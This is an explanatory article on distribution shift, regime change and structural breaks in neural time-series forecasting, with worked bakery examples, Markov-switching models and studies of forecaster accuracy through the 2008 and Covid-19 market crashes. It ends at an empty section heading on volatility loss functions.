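# Distribution shift and regime change in neural time-series forecasting, from ordinary markets to the Covid-19 crash

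## What is a learned forecaster, and what does it mean for its environment to change?

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as a bakery's daily sales, a city's hourly electricity use, or a share's closing price. Time-series forecasting estimates later values from earlier ones. A learned forecaster is a model that forecasts a series from its recent values, using parameters fitted to past data. An ordinary regression meets that definition, but most current work concerns neural networks, which have far more parameters and can represent far more kinds of relationships.

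A forecaster fitted to data describes the past. Distribution shift is any difference between the process that produced the training data and the process that produces the data in use. Examples range from a slow rise in road traffic to the abrupt market crash of March 2020. How much accuracy a forecaster loses, and whether older data could have prevented the loss, depend a good deal on the kind of change.

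### From a history to a forecast

The first step in fitting is to cut the history into pairs. Each pair has a context window, which is the $L$ most recent values up to some date, and a target consisting of the next $H$ values, where $H$ is the horizon. Suppose a bakery sells 96, 104, 120, 109, 101, 93 and 98 loaves in a week. With $L=3$ and $H=1$, the week yields four pairs, the first two being (96, 104, 120) with target 109 and (104, 120, 109) with target 101. A history of 1,000 days with 30-day windows and a seven-day horizon yields 964 pairs, most of which overlap.

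Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, write the forecaster as a function

$$f_\theta:\ \mathbb{R}^L \to \mathbb{R}^H, \qquad x \mapsto \hat y \approx y,$$

where $x$ is the context window, $y$ the target, $\hat y$ the forecast and $\theta$ the full set of parameters. Training looks for the parameters that make the average error over all $N$ pairs small:

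$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\rVert^2 .$$

The usual training algorithm starts from random parameters. It computes how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the error on a small batch of pairs, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Berthelier and colleagues typically used batches of 256 pairs and 1,200 passes through the data, with windows of 168 or 504 values and horizons of 24 to 504. After training, the parameters stay fixed unless someone refits them, and the network receives windows from later dates.

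A recurrent neural network processes its input window one value at a time. At each step it combines the new value with a hidden state, which is a list of numbers carried over from the previous step. *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning* (2026) describes this state as a memory of past inputs. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) add gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each step, so that a value from much earlier in the window can still affect the forecast.

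A transformer takes in the whole window at once. Its central operation, attention, computes a weighted average for each position over the others, with weights that depend on the values. PatchTST, a forecasting transformer from 2023, cuts the window into short patches and applies attention between them. *Bridging Deep Learning and Integer Linear Programming* (2026) rates such models as top-tier in accuracy but reports that they need a lot of computing power and training data.

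A time-series foundation model is a large forecaster, often a transformer, pretrained on many series from many fields. It can forecast a new series zero-shot, meaning without any training on that series. *TS-RAG* (2026) lists TimeGPT-1, ForecastPFN (pretrained on synthetic series) and MOIRAI (pretrained on a large open collection of real ones) as early examples. *Learning the Context of Errors* (2026) also includes attempts to reprogram existing language models to forecast numbers.

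### Errors, baselines and the order of dates

The error of a forecast is $e = y-\hat y$, the actual value minus the forecast. Mean absolute error (MAE) averages $|e|$, and mean squared error (MSE) averages $e^2$. Misses of 4, 4 and 4 loaves and misses of 1, 1 and 10 loaves both give an MAE of 4, but their MSEs are 16 and 34. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so an MSE over a period that includes a crash may mostly reflect the crash. The choice of measure also affects training, because the mean of the possible outcomes minimizes squared error and the median minimizes absolute error. In *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) object to researchers comparing models by MAE after training their own model to minimize absolute error and the competing models to minimize squared error.

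A forecast's error is hard to interpret without a baseline. The last-value forecast, also called the naive forecast, repeats the latest observation across the whole horizon. The historical average repeats the mean of all past observations. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, identifies the average as optimal for white noise, where values scatter independently around a fixed level, and the last value as optimal for a random walk, where each value equals the previous one plus a random step. The chapter also reports Morlidge's finding that, across several businesses, half of the forecasts in use did no better than the last value.

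Hewamalage and colleagues simulated a random walk, where no forecast can beat repeating the last value except by luck, and fitted several models to its step-to-step changes. The root mean squared error was 0.96 for repeating the last value, 0.98 for a neural network, 1.00 for a support vector machine and 1.01 for a random forest. On another random walk, with forecasts up to 60 steps ahead from a single date, repeating the last value had an error of 3.04 and the neural network had an error of 35.22.

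Share prices and exchange rates are close to random walks, so it is hard to forecast them better than by repeating the last value. Analysts therefore often study returns, the percentage changes in price from one period to the next. A share that goes from 100 to 103 has a return of 3%. Volatility is the size of typical fluctuations, usually measured as the standard deviation of returns. The lecture notes *Quantitative methods in finance* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) treat the level of returns as unpredictable but their scale as predictable. A forecaster that can't predict whether a price will rise or fall tomorrow can therefore still give useful forecasts of tomorrow's volatility.

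Researchers test a forecaster by dividing the history by date. They fit the model on a training period, choose between versions of it on a later validation period, and compute the final score on a still later test period. A random split would scatter days from the same crisis across all three periods and so hide the change being studied. Many evaluations also use a rolling origin, in which the forecast's start date moves forward through the test period and the observations it passes join the available history. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a score from a single fixed origin may reflect patterns peculiar to one stretch of time.

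### Changes in the inputs and changes in the relation

The distribution of context windows is $p(x)$, and the distribution of targets that follow a given window is $p(y\mid x)$. The training pairs come from the joint distribution $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, and either factor can change.

In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. For example, suppose a share price follows a random walk, moving between 90 and 110 during training and standing near 200 in the test period. Every input is new, but the rule has not changed, because tomorrow's price is still today's plus a random step. Hewamalage and colleagues show that, on a steadily rising series, machine-learning models without preprocessing forecast much worse once the values leave the training range.

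In concept drift, $p(y\mid x)$ changes, so the same recent past now tends to precede a different future. Strict definitions also hold $p(x)$ fixed, as in *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (Zhao, Liu and Prakash, 2025). The terminology is inconsistent across papers. Zhao and colleagues use "temporal shift" for a change in the inputs alone, while Berthelier and colleagues use it for input changes between periods and use "spatial shift" for input differences between series. "Concept shift" and "conditional shift" both mean roughly the same as concept drift.

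Covariate shift and concept shift also typically have different causes. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) attributes covariate shift to events such as a replaced sensor or the change of seasons, and concept shift to outside interventions and evolving system dynamics. Berthelier and colleagues use real data to plot a traffic sensor whose average changes between the training and test periods and two solar sensors with different distributions. They also plot a single electricity customer whose context windows are too similar for any rescaling of the inputs to separate, even though quite different horizons follow them.

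*Predict the Future from the Past* (Guo, Hu and Yang, 2023) studied classifiers that label investors' social-media posts from 2014 to 2016 as optimistic or pessimistic. The chance that a post containing "Tesla" was optimistic varied from month to month. The paper measured such changes across the whole vocabulary. Larger changes tended to go with larger losses of accuracy in the following month, with a rank correlation of 0.385 for BERT, a language model from an earlier generation. The correlation is moderate and these are classifiers, not forecasters, but the measured changes are a direct estimate of how far $p(y\mid x)$ moved.

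The bakery makes the types easier to compare. Choi, Shook and Dubrawski (2026), in *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models*, generate test series from the equation

$$x_t = \mu + \phi\,(x_{t-1}-\mu) + \varepsilon_t ,$$

where $\mu$ is the long-run level, $\phi$ the share of today's deviation that persists until tomorrow, and $\varepsilon_t$ a random surprise. Multiply their standard values by 200 and the result could be bread: an average of 100 loaves a day, $\phi = 0.6$, and surprises with a standard deviation of 12. After a day with 120 sales the best forecast is $100 + 0.6\times 20 = 112$. With $\phi=0$ this rule would be the historical average and with $\phi=1$ the last value, so the fitted rule sits between the two baselines.

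Now let the bakery's environment change while the rule stays as it was:

- *Level.* A competitor closes and average sales rise to 160.
- *Scale.* The surprises grow from a standard deviation of 12 to 30, around the old average.
- *Shape.* The surprises keep their mean and standard deviation but become lopsided: on nine days in ten sales fall 4 loaves short of expectation, and on the tenth a bulk order adds 36.
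- *Relation.* Customers start to buy for two days at a time, so a busy day now precedes a slack one and $\phi$ becomes $-0.6$.

The expected squared errors for one-day forecasts follow from the equation. The historical average stays at its training value of 100.

| Condition | Fitted rule | Last value | Historical average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 144 | 180 | 225 |
| Level rises to 160 | 720 | 180 | 3,825 |
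| Scale of surprises rises to 30 | 900 | 1,125 | 1,406 |
| Shape becomes lopsided | 144 | 180 | 225 |
| Relation reverses | 468 | 720 | 225 |

The fitted rule's error is largest after the change of scale because the days became harder to forecast, but the rule still does better there than the last value or the historical average. After the change of level, the last value forecasts best by a wide margin because it moves with the series. After the reversal, the historical average forecasts best because it ignores yesterday's value. The change of shape does not show up in the squared errors, but a baker who bakes to the forecast now runs out badly one day in ten.

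A change in level, scale or shape can affect both $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$. The move to 160 loaves changes the inputs, but it also changes the relation. After a day of 160 sales, the old rule forecasts 136, while the new average outcome is 160. The reversal comes close to pure concept drift, since single-day sales keep the same average and spread. But it is pure only for a one-day window, because a two-day window would contain the new alternation of busy and slack days. In forecasting generally, a change in the relation soon changes the inputs too, because today's target is part of tomorrow's context window. Pure concept drift is therefore probably rare in practice, and there is little evidence on it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (2025), a survey, found little research aimed at it specifically, and Zhao and colleagues made the same complaint later that year.

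### Regimes that return and breaks that do not

The types of shift describe what changed, but not whether the old or new conditions will ever come back. A regime is a period or condition in which a series follows roughly stable rules. Regimes can recur, as recessions (broad declines in economic activity that last more than a few months) and spells of high volatility do. A structural break is a lasting change at a point in time, with no presumption that the old rules will return. Vansteenberghe's examples are a policy reform and a currency changeover.

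Econometricians have a compact way to write both. In a Markov-switching model, which Song and Woźniak (2020), in *Markov Switching*, review, an unobserved state $s_t$ selects the parameters in force:

$$y_t = \mu_{s_t} + \beta_{s_t}\, y_{t-1} + \sigma_{s_t}\,\varepsilon_t .$$

A matrix gives the probability of moving from each state (row) to each other state (column) in one period. Here are two such matrices with made-up monthly numbers, for a calm state and a crisis state:

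$$P_{\text{regimes}}=\begin{bmatrix}0.98 & 0.02\\ 0.10 & 0.90\end{bmatrix}, \qquad P_{\text{break}}=\begin{bmatrix}0.98 & 0.02\\ 0 & 1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Under the left-hand matrix, calm spells last 50 months on average and crises last 10, so the series spends a sixth of its time in crisis. Thirty years of monthly data would contain about 60 crisis months, in perhaps six episodes. Under the right-hand matrix, which Song and Woźniak call a change-point model, the series leaves the old state once and never returns.

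How useful past data is depends on whether old regimes can return. If crises recur, the archive already contains pairs of windows and targets from the right distribution, and the forecaster has to identify the current state from recent values. After a true break, the archive contains no such pairs. Some of it may still help, since a bakery whose average sales jump for good can keep its weekly rhythm, but the part of the relation that changed has to be learned from new observations, which take time to accumulate. *Underlying Core Inflation with Multiple Regimes* (2024) notes that when every inflation regime is unique, a proper estimate needs quite a few observations from the newest one, even if the date of the break is known. A model with recurring states can start sooner, and earlier data from the same state may improve its estimates.

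Researchers who build artificial markets choose the matrix themselves. *FinStressTS* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for financial forecasting, includes series with Up, Stable and Down regimes, each with its own mean and volatility. The regime can change only between blocks of fixed length. The benchmark labels these switches structural breaks even though the states can recur, so a reader cannot infer from the label alone whether older data could help.

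In real data the matrix is unknown, and a state that has occurred once looks the same in the record whether or not it will return. Song and Woźniak mention a model of the US economy whose most volatile state coincided with Paul Volcker's term as chair of the Federal Reserve. The model allows that state to recur, but whether the conditions of those years could return is a judgement about monetary policy that can't be determined from the model's fit. They also cite evidence that a model in which every state can recur captures similar patterns to a change-point model and fits later data no worse. Some newer variants place no limit on the number of states, so a forecaster can pool a new period with similar old ones or treat it as a new state.

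## Why does a network trained on the past lose accuracy after a change?

After training, a network applies the same function to every context window. If the process that generates the data then changes, the network's forecasts can become less accurate for several reasons, and a market crash can involve all of them at once. Experiments on simulated data separate these causes better than real crises do, because the experimenter can change one thing and hold the rest fixed.

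### Training on an average

Training minimizes the average error over all pairs of windows and targets, and a rare condition contributes few of those pairs. Take the two-state market described earlier, which spends five-sixths of its months in calm and one-sixth in crisis, and suppose returns average 1% in calm months and −5% in crisis months. If a network can't tell the two states apart, the forecast that minimizes squared error is the overall mean, which is zero. That forecast is off by one percentage point in calm months and five in crisis months.

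A network that can identify the state from recent values does better once a crisis is under way, but not at its start. After a calm month, the chance of a crisis in the next month is 2%, so the best forecast is $0.98\times 1 - 0.02\times 5 = 0.88\%$. If the crisis comes, this forecast is nearly six points too high. More training data would not fix this, because 0.88% is already the best forecast that can be made from the available information.

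Squared error gives more weight to large movements, so averaging over regimes can favour the rarer one. Suppose each month's deviation from the mean tends to be 0.6 times the previous one in calm months and −0.6 times the previous one in crises. Suppose also that calm months are five times as common, but deviations are three times as large in crises. A single slope fitted to all months weights each regime by its frequency times the squared size of its deviations, so the weights of calm and crisis months are in the ratio 5 to 9. The fitted slope is $(5\times 0.6 - 9\times 0.6)/14 \approx -0.17$, which has the wrong sign for calm months and is much too weak for crises.

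In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) give an example of a pattern that was too rare in training. They trained two small models, NHITS (a neural network) and LightGBM (a collection of decision trees), on synthetic hourly series and tested them on real ones. Few of the synthetic series had a daily cycle. On a scale where 1 means that the daily cycle accounts for all the variation around the trend, the median series scored about 0.03 in the synthetic collection and 0.92 in the real data. Adding daily and weekly cycles to the same synthetic series and retraining the models reduced errors on the real data by 43 to 63%. The errors were still 1.3 to 2.5 times as large as those of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last full cycle, so the missing cycles were only part of the problem.

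### Windows unlike any in training

A network can also fail when the true relation hasn't changed. Training only constrains the fitted function near the training windows. For inputs far from those windows, the forecast depends mostly on the architecture. In an LSTM, for example, each number in the hidden state is a gate value between 0 and 1 multiplied by a value between −1 and 1. If the forecast is a weighted sum of those numbers, it has a maximum, however high the inputs go.

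Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, studied a similar limit in transformers, using regression from examples rather than forecasting. The network receives several noise-free points on a curve and predicts the curve's height at a new position. The curves' coefficients lay between −1 and 1 in training. The test widened that range but left the positions unchanged. For straight lines, the mean squared error was 0.000009 on the training range, 0.04 at twice the range, 4.29 at five times and 27.06 at ten times. Least squares was exact on the same points at every range. Some of the increase in the network's error comes from the larger targets, but even predicting zero every time would give an error of only about 44 at ten times the range.

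The paper traces part of this failure to the normalization step at the end of many transformers, which subtracts the mean of a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. The resulting list can't exceed a fixed size, and the paper proves that this also limits the size of the network's output. A network trained without the final step had no such limit, but its error still rose sharply outside the training range. The paper also reports that attention could concentrate on a few of the examples. Rescaling each set of examples by the size of its own outputs changed the error levels but didn't remove the failure.

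A window can be unlike the training data even if every value in it is ordinary. Haque, Goudar and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSynth*, trained 12 forecasting models on simulated waves and tested them on waves of lower and higher frequency. In one family of signals, the training frequencies ranged from 0.85 to 1.10 cycles per second and the test frequencies from 0.35 to 1.60. All the models made larger frequency errors as the test waves moved further from the training range.

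The linear models' errors rose little under these shifts only because the models were already inaccurate, predicting just a simple oscillation or the overall mean. On waves from the training range, the three linear models had mean absolute errors of 0.079 to 0.089, compared with 0.027 for PatchTST and 0.011 for the best convolutional network. A small rise in error after a change is weak evidence of robustness unless the model was accurate before it.

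### When the relation itself changes

After concept drift, even a perfect fit to the old data gives the wrong forecasts, as the bakery's rule did once busy days began to precede slack ones. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) simulates another such change to test a correction to averaged forecasts. The correction helps when the underlying series are persistent, meaning that high values tend to follow high values. Halfway through the simulation, the persistence of two processes falls from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.1. The correction then raises the mean squared error by 11% if its strength is fixed and by 21% if its strength is estimated from the history. Re-estimating the strength did not help because the history still contained data from the old regime. Over the full sample, both versions appear to reduce the error by about a quarter, so a single overall score would not show that they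 raised it after the change.

Sometimes the relation between inputs and target seems to change because the model lacks an input. Zhao and colleagues argue that past values of outside variables often can't determine the target, because their values during the forecast period also matter. In their example, an outbreak of influenza-like illness can follow extreme cold in winter or extreme heat in summer. If a model receives only past weather, similar input windows can therefore lead to different outcomes. The relation might be stable once the missing variable is included, but that variable's future values are usually unknown, and forecasting them may be as hard as forecasting the target.

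### The pull of the old mean

The best understood of these failures involves a change in the mean. Suppose a model has learned the rule

$$\hat y_{t+1} = 10 + 0.8\,(y_t - 10),$$

which has the same form as the bakery's rule, with a mean of 10, and was correct for the training data. Now the true mean drops to 4 and the 0.8 stays the same. The series drifts down towards its new mean, but every forecast still includes a pull towards 10.

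| Current value | Expected next value | Model's forecast | Last-value forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 10 | 10 |
| 8.8 | 7.84 | 9.04 | 8.8 |
| 6 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.2 | 4 |

The model's forecast is always 1.2 too high. At 8.8, it forecasts a rise even though the series is falling. The last-value forecast is also 1.2 too high at first, but its bias shrinks to zero as the series settles at 4.

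The problem gets worse at longer horizons, because the model applies the pull again at each step. From $y_t = 4$, the forecast for $h$ steps ahead is $10 - 6\times 0.8^h$, while the expected value is still 4. The bias is therefore

$$6\,(1-0.8^h),$$

which is 1.2 at one step, about 4.0 at five steps and about 5.4 at ten. It approaches 6, the full distance between the two means. The last-value forecast has no such bias at any horizon, which is why naive forecasts often beat fitted models after a break.

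They don't always, because the last value carries that day's noise into the forecast. Let $\delta$ be the shift in the mean, $V$ the variance of the series around its mean and $\phi$ the share of a deviation that persists (0.8 here). Once the series has settled, the difference between the two mean squared errors at horizon $h$ is

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{last value}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{model}} = (1-\phi^h)^2\,(V-\delta^2).$$

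So the last value forecasts better than the outdated model, at every horizon, if the mean has moved by more than one standard deviation of the series. After a smaller shift, the outdated model is still the better choice. The bakery's jump from 100 to 160 loaves was four standard deviations, so the last value was much more accurate.

A change in persistence reduces accuracy less than a shift in the mean does. If the mean stays at 10 and persistence falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the old rule's one-step squared error is about 38% higher than the correct rule's, but its forecasts are too high as often as they are too low. After a shift in the mean, the errors are all in the same direction, so they don't cancel.

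Econometricians explained this problem well before the current neural forecasters existed. They call a change in the mean a location shift. Their equilibrium-correction models pull forecasts back towards a long-run level or relationship. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, credits Clements and Hendry's books of 1998 and 1999 with showing that such models are not robust to abrupt changes in the equilibrium. Hendry (2005) adds that after a shift the models' forecasts tend to move in the opposite direction to the data, as in the second row of the table.

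One remedy is to forecast changes instead of levels. Subtracting the learned rule at one step from the same rule at the next gives

$$\hat y_{t+1} = y_t + 0.8\,(y_t - y_{t-1}).$$

The 10 has dropped out, so the forecast is no longer pulled back to the old mean. The forecast is also noisier, and in this example its one-step error variance is twice that of a correctly specified rule. Hendry describes the same trade-off of less bias for more variance, and the review notes that several such transformations reduce the model to a naive forecast that is often hard to beat.

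A nonlinear network trained on a series that fluctuates around 10 can learn the same pull toward that level, because low values in its training data tended to precede rises. Another experiment by Sprangers and colleagues shows that the effect also depends on how much of the history the model uses. They generated panels of 300 monthly series, each 144 months long, and made copies that were identical until a single jump in level of three standard deviations. Three methods then forecast the last 18 months of both versions. The table gives the increase in error caused by the jump, measured in mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the MAE by that of a simple benchmark.

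| Position of the jump | Seasonal naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months before the forecast | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 18 months before | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 6 months before | 1.14 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| 1 month before | 1.62 | 1.44 | 1.90 |
| 6 months into the forecast | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.33 |

Without a jump, NHITS had the lowest error, at 0.72, against 0.81 for AutoETS and 1.01 for the seasonal naive forecast. A jump 36 months back had almost no effect on NHITS, since its 18-month context window came entirely from the new level. With a jump six months back, the window held twelve months at the old level and six at the new one, and the error nearly tripled. AutoETS, an automatic form of exponential smoothing, updates its estimate of the level with each observation and had mostly adjusted after six months. The seasonal naive forecast did badly after the same jump because it repeats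 values from a year earlier, half of which came from before the jump. A naive forecast is thus robust only if the values it repeats are recent enough. When the jump came during the forecast period, all three methods failed to a similar degree.

### Flexible models and narrow training data

A flexible model can fit the same training data with many different functions. These functions may give similar forecasts on familiar windows and different forecasts elsewhere, and training error doesn't show which one will still work after a change. More functions fit the data when the data vary little. This is the usual argument that larger or more complex networks overfit to calm periods.

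In *SLiDE*, Pütz, Glavas and colleagues (2026) tested the argument by changing one component of a forecaster. Their model summarizes the history in a list of numbers and moves that list forward in time by multiplying it by a fixed matrix. The more flexible version replaces the matrix with a small neural network. Both versions forecast a simulated mechanical system driven by an outside force. When the force followed the same kind of pattern in training and testing, the flexible version had a mean absolute error of 0.035, against 0.085 for the matrix version. But when the test used an unfamiliar pattern of force on the same system, the flexible version did worse, with an error of 0.741 against 0.296.

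The same comparison on electricity prices and shop sales produced only small differences over the full test sets. The gap reappeared in a small group of sales forecasts for which more items were on promotion than at any point in the training data. On those forecasts, the original model's error was 18% lower than the flexible version's.

Simpler models are not always safer. In the same mechanical test, DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, had an MAE of 0.793 on the familiar pattern and 1.354 on the unfamiliar one, worse than both versions of SLiDE. The fixed matrix probably helped because it suited the system, and a restriction that doesn't suit the data makes a model inaccurate everywhere. *Investigating Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) also found that patch-based transformers and some simpler feedforward networks generalized to unfamiliar series where linear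 models and other transformers struggled.

Comparisons between whole models are harder to interpret. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues, 2025) compares forecasts of one home's daily electricity use. A transformer with fewer than 50,000 parameters, trained from scratch, had an MAE of 4.28. TimesFM, a pretrained model with 500 million parameters, had an MAE of 4.49 after further training on the same data. The result shows that a much larger model can fail to improve accuracy, but it doesn't identify the cause, because the models also differ in design and training history.

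### Forecasting a volatile market after training only on calmer ones

In *Physics-Informed Convolutional Transformer for Predicting Volatility Surface*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2023) deliberately kept volatile periods out of training. They forecast the implied volatility of options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. An option is a contract to buy or sell at a set price by or on a future date, and its implied volatility is the level of volatility that would justify its market price under a standard formula, the Black–Scholes model. Implied volatility differs between options, and Kim and colleagues arranged each day's values in a grid of 20 contract prices by 20 expiry dates, called a volatility surface. They used ten days of surfaces to forecast the next day's surface.

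The study compared five networks. ConvLSTM is an LSTM adapted to grids, and SA-ConvLSTM adds attention to it. ConvTF is a transformer adapted to grids, and PI-ConvTF adds a penalty for forecasts that conflict with the Black–Scholes equation. The fifth, PINN, is a plainer network with a similar penalty.

In the original test, the training data ran from January 2004 to the end of 2019, which included the 2008 financial crisis, and the test data ran from January 2020 to August 2021. For the second experiment, the team selected the days when average implied volatility exceeded about 0.31, the 95th percentile of all values. These days fell into two periods, from 26 September 2008 to 11 May 2009 and from 5 March to 21 April 2020. To test on the first period, the team trained only on data from January 2004 up to the day before it began. To test on the second, they trained on the data between the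 two periods. The table shows the mean percentage errors.

| Network | Original test, 2020–21 | 2008 crisis, no volatile period in training | Covid crash, no volatile period in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINN | 16.5 | 30.5 | 31.4 |
| ConvLSTM | 8.4 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| SA-ConvLSTM | 8.4 | 22.6 | 17.3 |
| ConvTF | 5.8 | 66.5 | 21.4 |
| PI-ConvTF | 4.9 | 65.2 | 22.7 |

The transformers clearly outperformed the LSTMs before the change but did worse than them afterward. Kim and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the transformers are more complex than the LSTMs and need more varied training data.

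The increase from the first column to the others overstates the effect of the exclusion, because the test periods differ. The original test averages over more than 19 months, most of them less turbulent than the crash, while the Covid test covers only 33 trading days at the height of the crash. Those days would have been hard to forecast with any training data. The 2008 result also comes from a much shorter training period, as the paper notes, of less than five years, with the last fifth set aside for validation. The error of 66.5% may be due as much to the shortage of data as to the absence of a crisis in the training data.

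The change in ranking is better evidence than the size of the errors, because all the networks in a column were tested on the same days. In the original test, the paper's daily results show that PI-ConvTF did particularly well in the first weeks of the pandemic. After training without 2008, it did worse than both LSTMs at the height of the same crash. But the second training set also left out the quieter years before 2008, so the absence of 2008 may not be the only reason the ranking changed.

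The experiment also cannot establish that overfitting was the cause. The cut-off that defined the volatile periods put the test surfaces above the usual range of the training data, and a transformer may extrapolate worse than an LSTM. Training transformers of several sizes on the same calm years would help separate the two explanations, but Kim and colleagues compared only one main configuration of each network.

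## How is robustness measured across volatile and ordinary periods?

Forecast errors usually rise in a crisis, partly because models get worse and partly because the days get harder to forecast, as they did in Kim and colleagues' crash test. To separate the two causes, researchers define the regimes before scoring anything, score each regime separately, compare the model with a baseline on the same days, and test whether the difference could be due to chance. Choices at each step can change the result.

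### Deciding which days are volatile

The simplest way to define regimes is by date. Brini (2026), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, compares 17 volatility forecasters before and after 1 March 2020. *Heads, Not Backbones* (2026) scores forecasts of returns within named periods, such as the 1970s, the 2008 crisis and Covid. Economists often use official recession dates. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research sets the US dates, but with a long delay. For example, it announced in December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007.

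Another option is to sort days by volatility. *RegimeFolio* (2025) divides them into three equal groups by the VIX, an index of the implied volatility of S&P 500 options, and the top group starts at 23.1. Researchers can also let an algorithm search the series for breaks. *Data-Driven Detection of Volatility Regimes and Sector-Level Asymmetry During Sovereign Default* (2026) uses this method to place breaks in Sri Lankan share returns on 11 February 2020, 25 January 2022 and 6 December 2022. The standard deviation of daily returns was 0.56% before the first break and 1.42% between the first and the second. Researchers don't have to judge which events mattered, but the search uses the whole series, so nobody could have known the dates at the time.

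Whether a model appears robust can depend on how the volatile period is defined. *Regime-Gated Residual Mixture-of-Experts for Cross-Sectional Volatility Forecasting* (2026) compares a new network with a simpler one by the correlation, across shares, between forecast and actual volatility. The new network's correlation was higher by 0.0048 over the full sample, by 0.0207 in the most volatile tenth of it, and by 0.0322 during 104 days of the Covid crisis. Within ten days of a change of regime, the gain was only 0.0031. The new network's advantage was therefore larger than usual during sustained turbulence, but not at its start.

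However volatile periods are defined, sorting days by the outcome that the models had to forecast biases the comparison, because scores on the extreme days favor models that always predict extremes. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows this with a simulation in which each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. The "perfect" forecaster forecasts the predictable part exactly, and the "extremist" always adds 2.5 to it. Over all cases, their mean absolute errors are 0.64 and 2.51. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the perfect forecaster's error is 1.35 and the extremist's is 1.16.

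Sorting by something known when the forecast was made, such as the previous month's volatility, avoids this bias. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends sorting by the forecast itself. Kim and colleagues instead sorted by implied volatility, which their networks had to forecast. The bias is probably small in their case, because implied volatility changes slowly and one of the periods lasted more than seven months, but it would favour networks that tend to forecast high.

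Regime labels defined without hindsight can fail to separate the most volatile days from the rest. Chagas, Bento and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Regime Bias Auditing for Volatility Forecasting*, studied two cryptocurrencies and five exchange-traded funds. They grouped 64-day windows of market data from the training period into calm, intermediate and stress regimes, then assigned each later window to the nearest group. In the test period, average volatility was slightly lower in the stress regime (0.047) than in the intermediate one (0.049), probably because the intermediate regime contained more cryptocurrency.

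### Harder days and worse forecasts

Suppose daily returns are unpredictable, with a mean of zero, and their standard deviation rises from 1% to 4%. The best possible forecast is zero every day, before and after the change. Its mean squared error equals the variance of returns, so it becomes 16 times as large. The forecaster has lost no skill, because no other forecast would have done better.

Skill is accuracy relative to a baseline on the same days. A common measure is one minus the ratio of the model's error to the baseline's. When the errors are squared and the baseline is the historical average, this is the out-of-sample $R^2$:

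$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_t (y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t-\bar y_t)^2},$$

where $\bar y_t$ is the average of the data available before the forecast. A perfect forecaster scores 1, the baseline scores 0, and anything worse than the baseline scores below 0. Some papers use the average of the test period for $\bar y_t$, which no forecaster could have known.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal after a change. The bakery example gives these scores for the rule that was correct before the change:

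| Condition | Squared error | $R^2$ against historical average | Skill against last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 144 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Scale of surprises rises | 900 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Level rises | 720 | 0.81 | −3.00 |
| Relation reverses | 468 | −1.08 | 0.35 |

When the surprises grow, the error rises sixfold and both skill scores stay the same, as they should. When average sales jump to 160 loaves, $R^2$ more than doubles because the historical average has become a very poor baseline, even though the rule now has four times the error of the last-value forecast. After the reversal, the last-value forecast is the baseline that makes the rule look good. A robustness claim therefore needs at least two baselines, including one that adapts quickly.

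MASE, which Sprangers and colleagues used, also divides by a baseline's error, but usually one from different days:

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\text{MAE of the forecasts in the test period}}{\text{MAE of the last-value forecast in the training period}}.$$

For seasonal data, the denominator of MASE uses the seasonal naive forecast. This scaling makes errors comparable between series, such as bread and electricity, but not between calm and crisis periods. In the example with unpredictable returns, the best possible forecaster's MASE is four times as high after the change because the denominator still comes from the calm period. Comparing regimes requires measuring the baseline's error on the same days as the model's.

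A forecast can also have a low average error and still fail on the days that matter. In an example from Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), who built the forecasting benchmark TIME, the pretrained model TimesFM 2.5 had a MASE of 0.662, about a third below the baseline's error, but its forecast missed the spikes in the series.

In Chagas and colleagues' test, PatchTST's average error was zero to three decimal places because forecasts that were too high in some regimes offset forecasts that were too low in others. The model had the worst score of 16 on a measure that compares the largest bias in any one regime with the overall bias (lower is better). An LSTM and a regularized linear regression had nearly the same overall accuracy, but scored 1.37 and 0.73 on that measure.

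Robustness can also be tested by damaging the inputs while keeping the days the same. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, ran 21 models on six datasets, with and without artificial faults such as a displaced shock or a failing sensor. The values to forecast were identical in both versions, so harder days can't explain any increase in error. Models that were more accurate on clean data tended to be less robust, and the one with the second-lowest clean error became the worst of all. However, these faults affect only the inputs, whereas in a market crash the recorded prices are usually correct but later prices behave differently from earlier ones.

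### A loss for volatility forecasts

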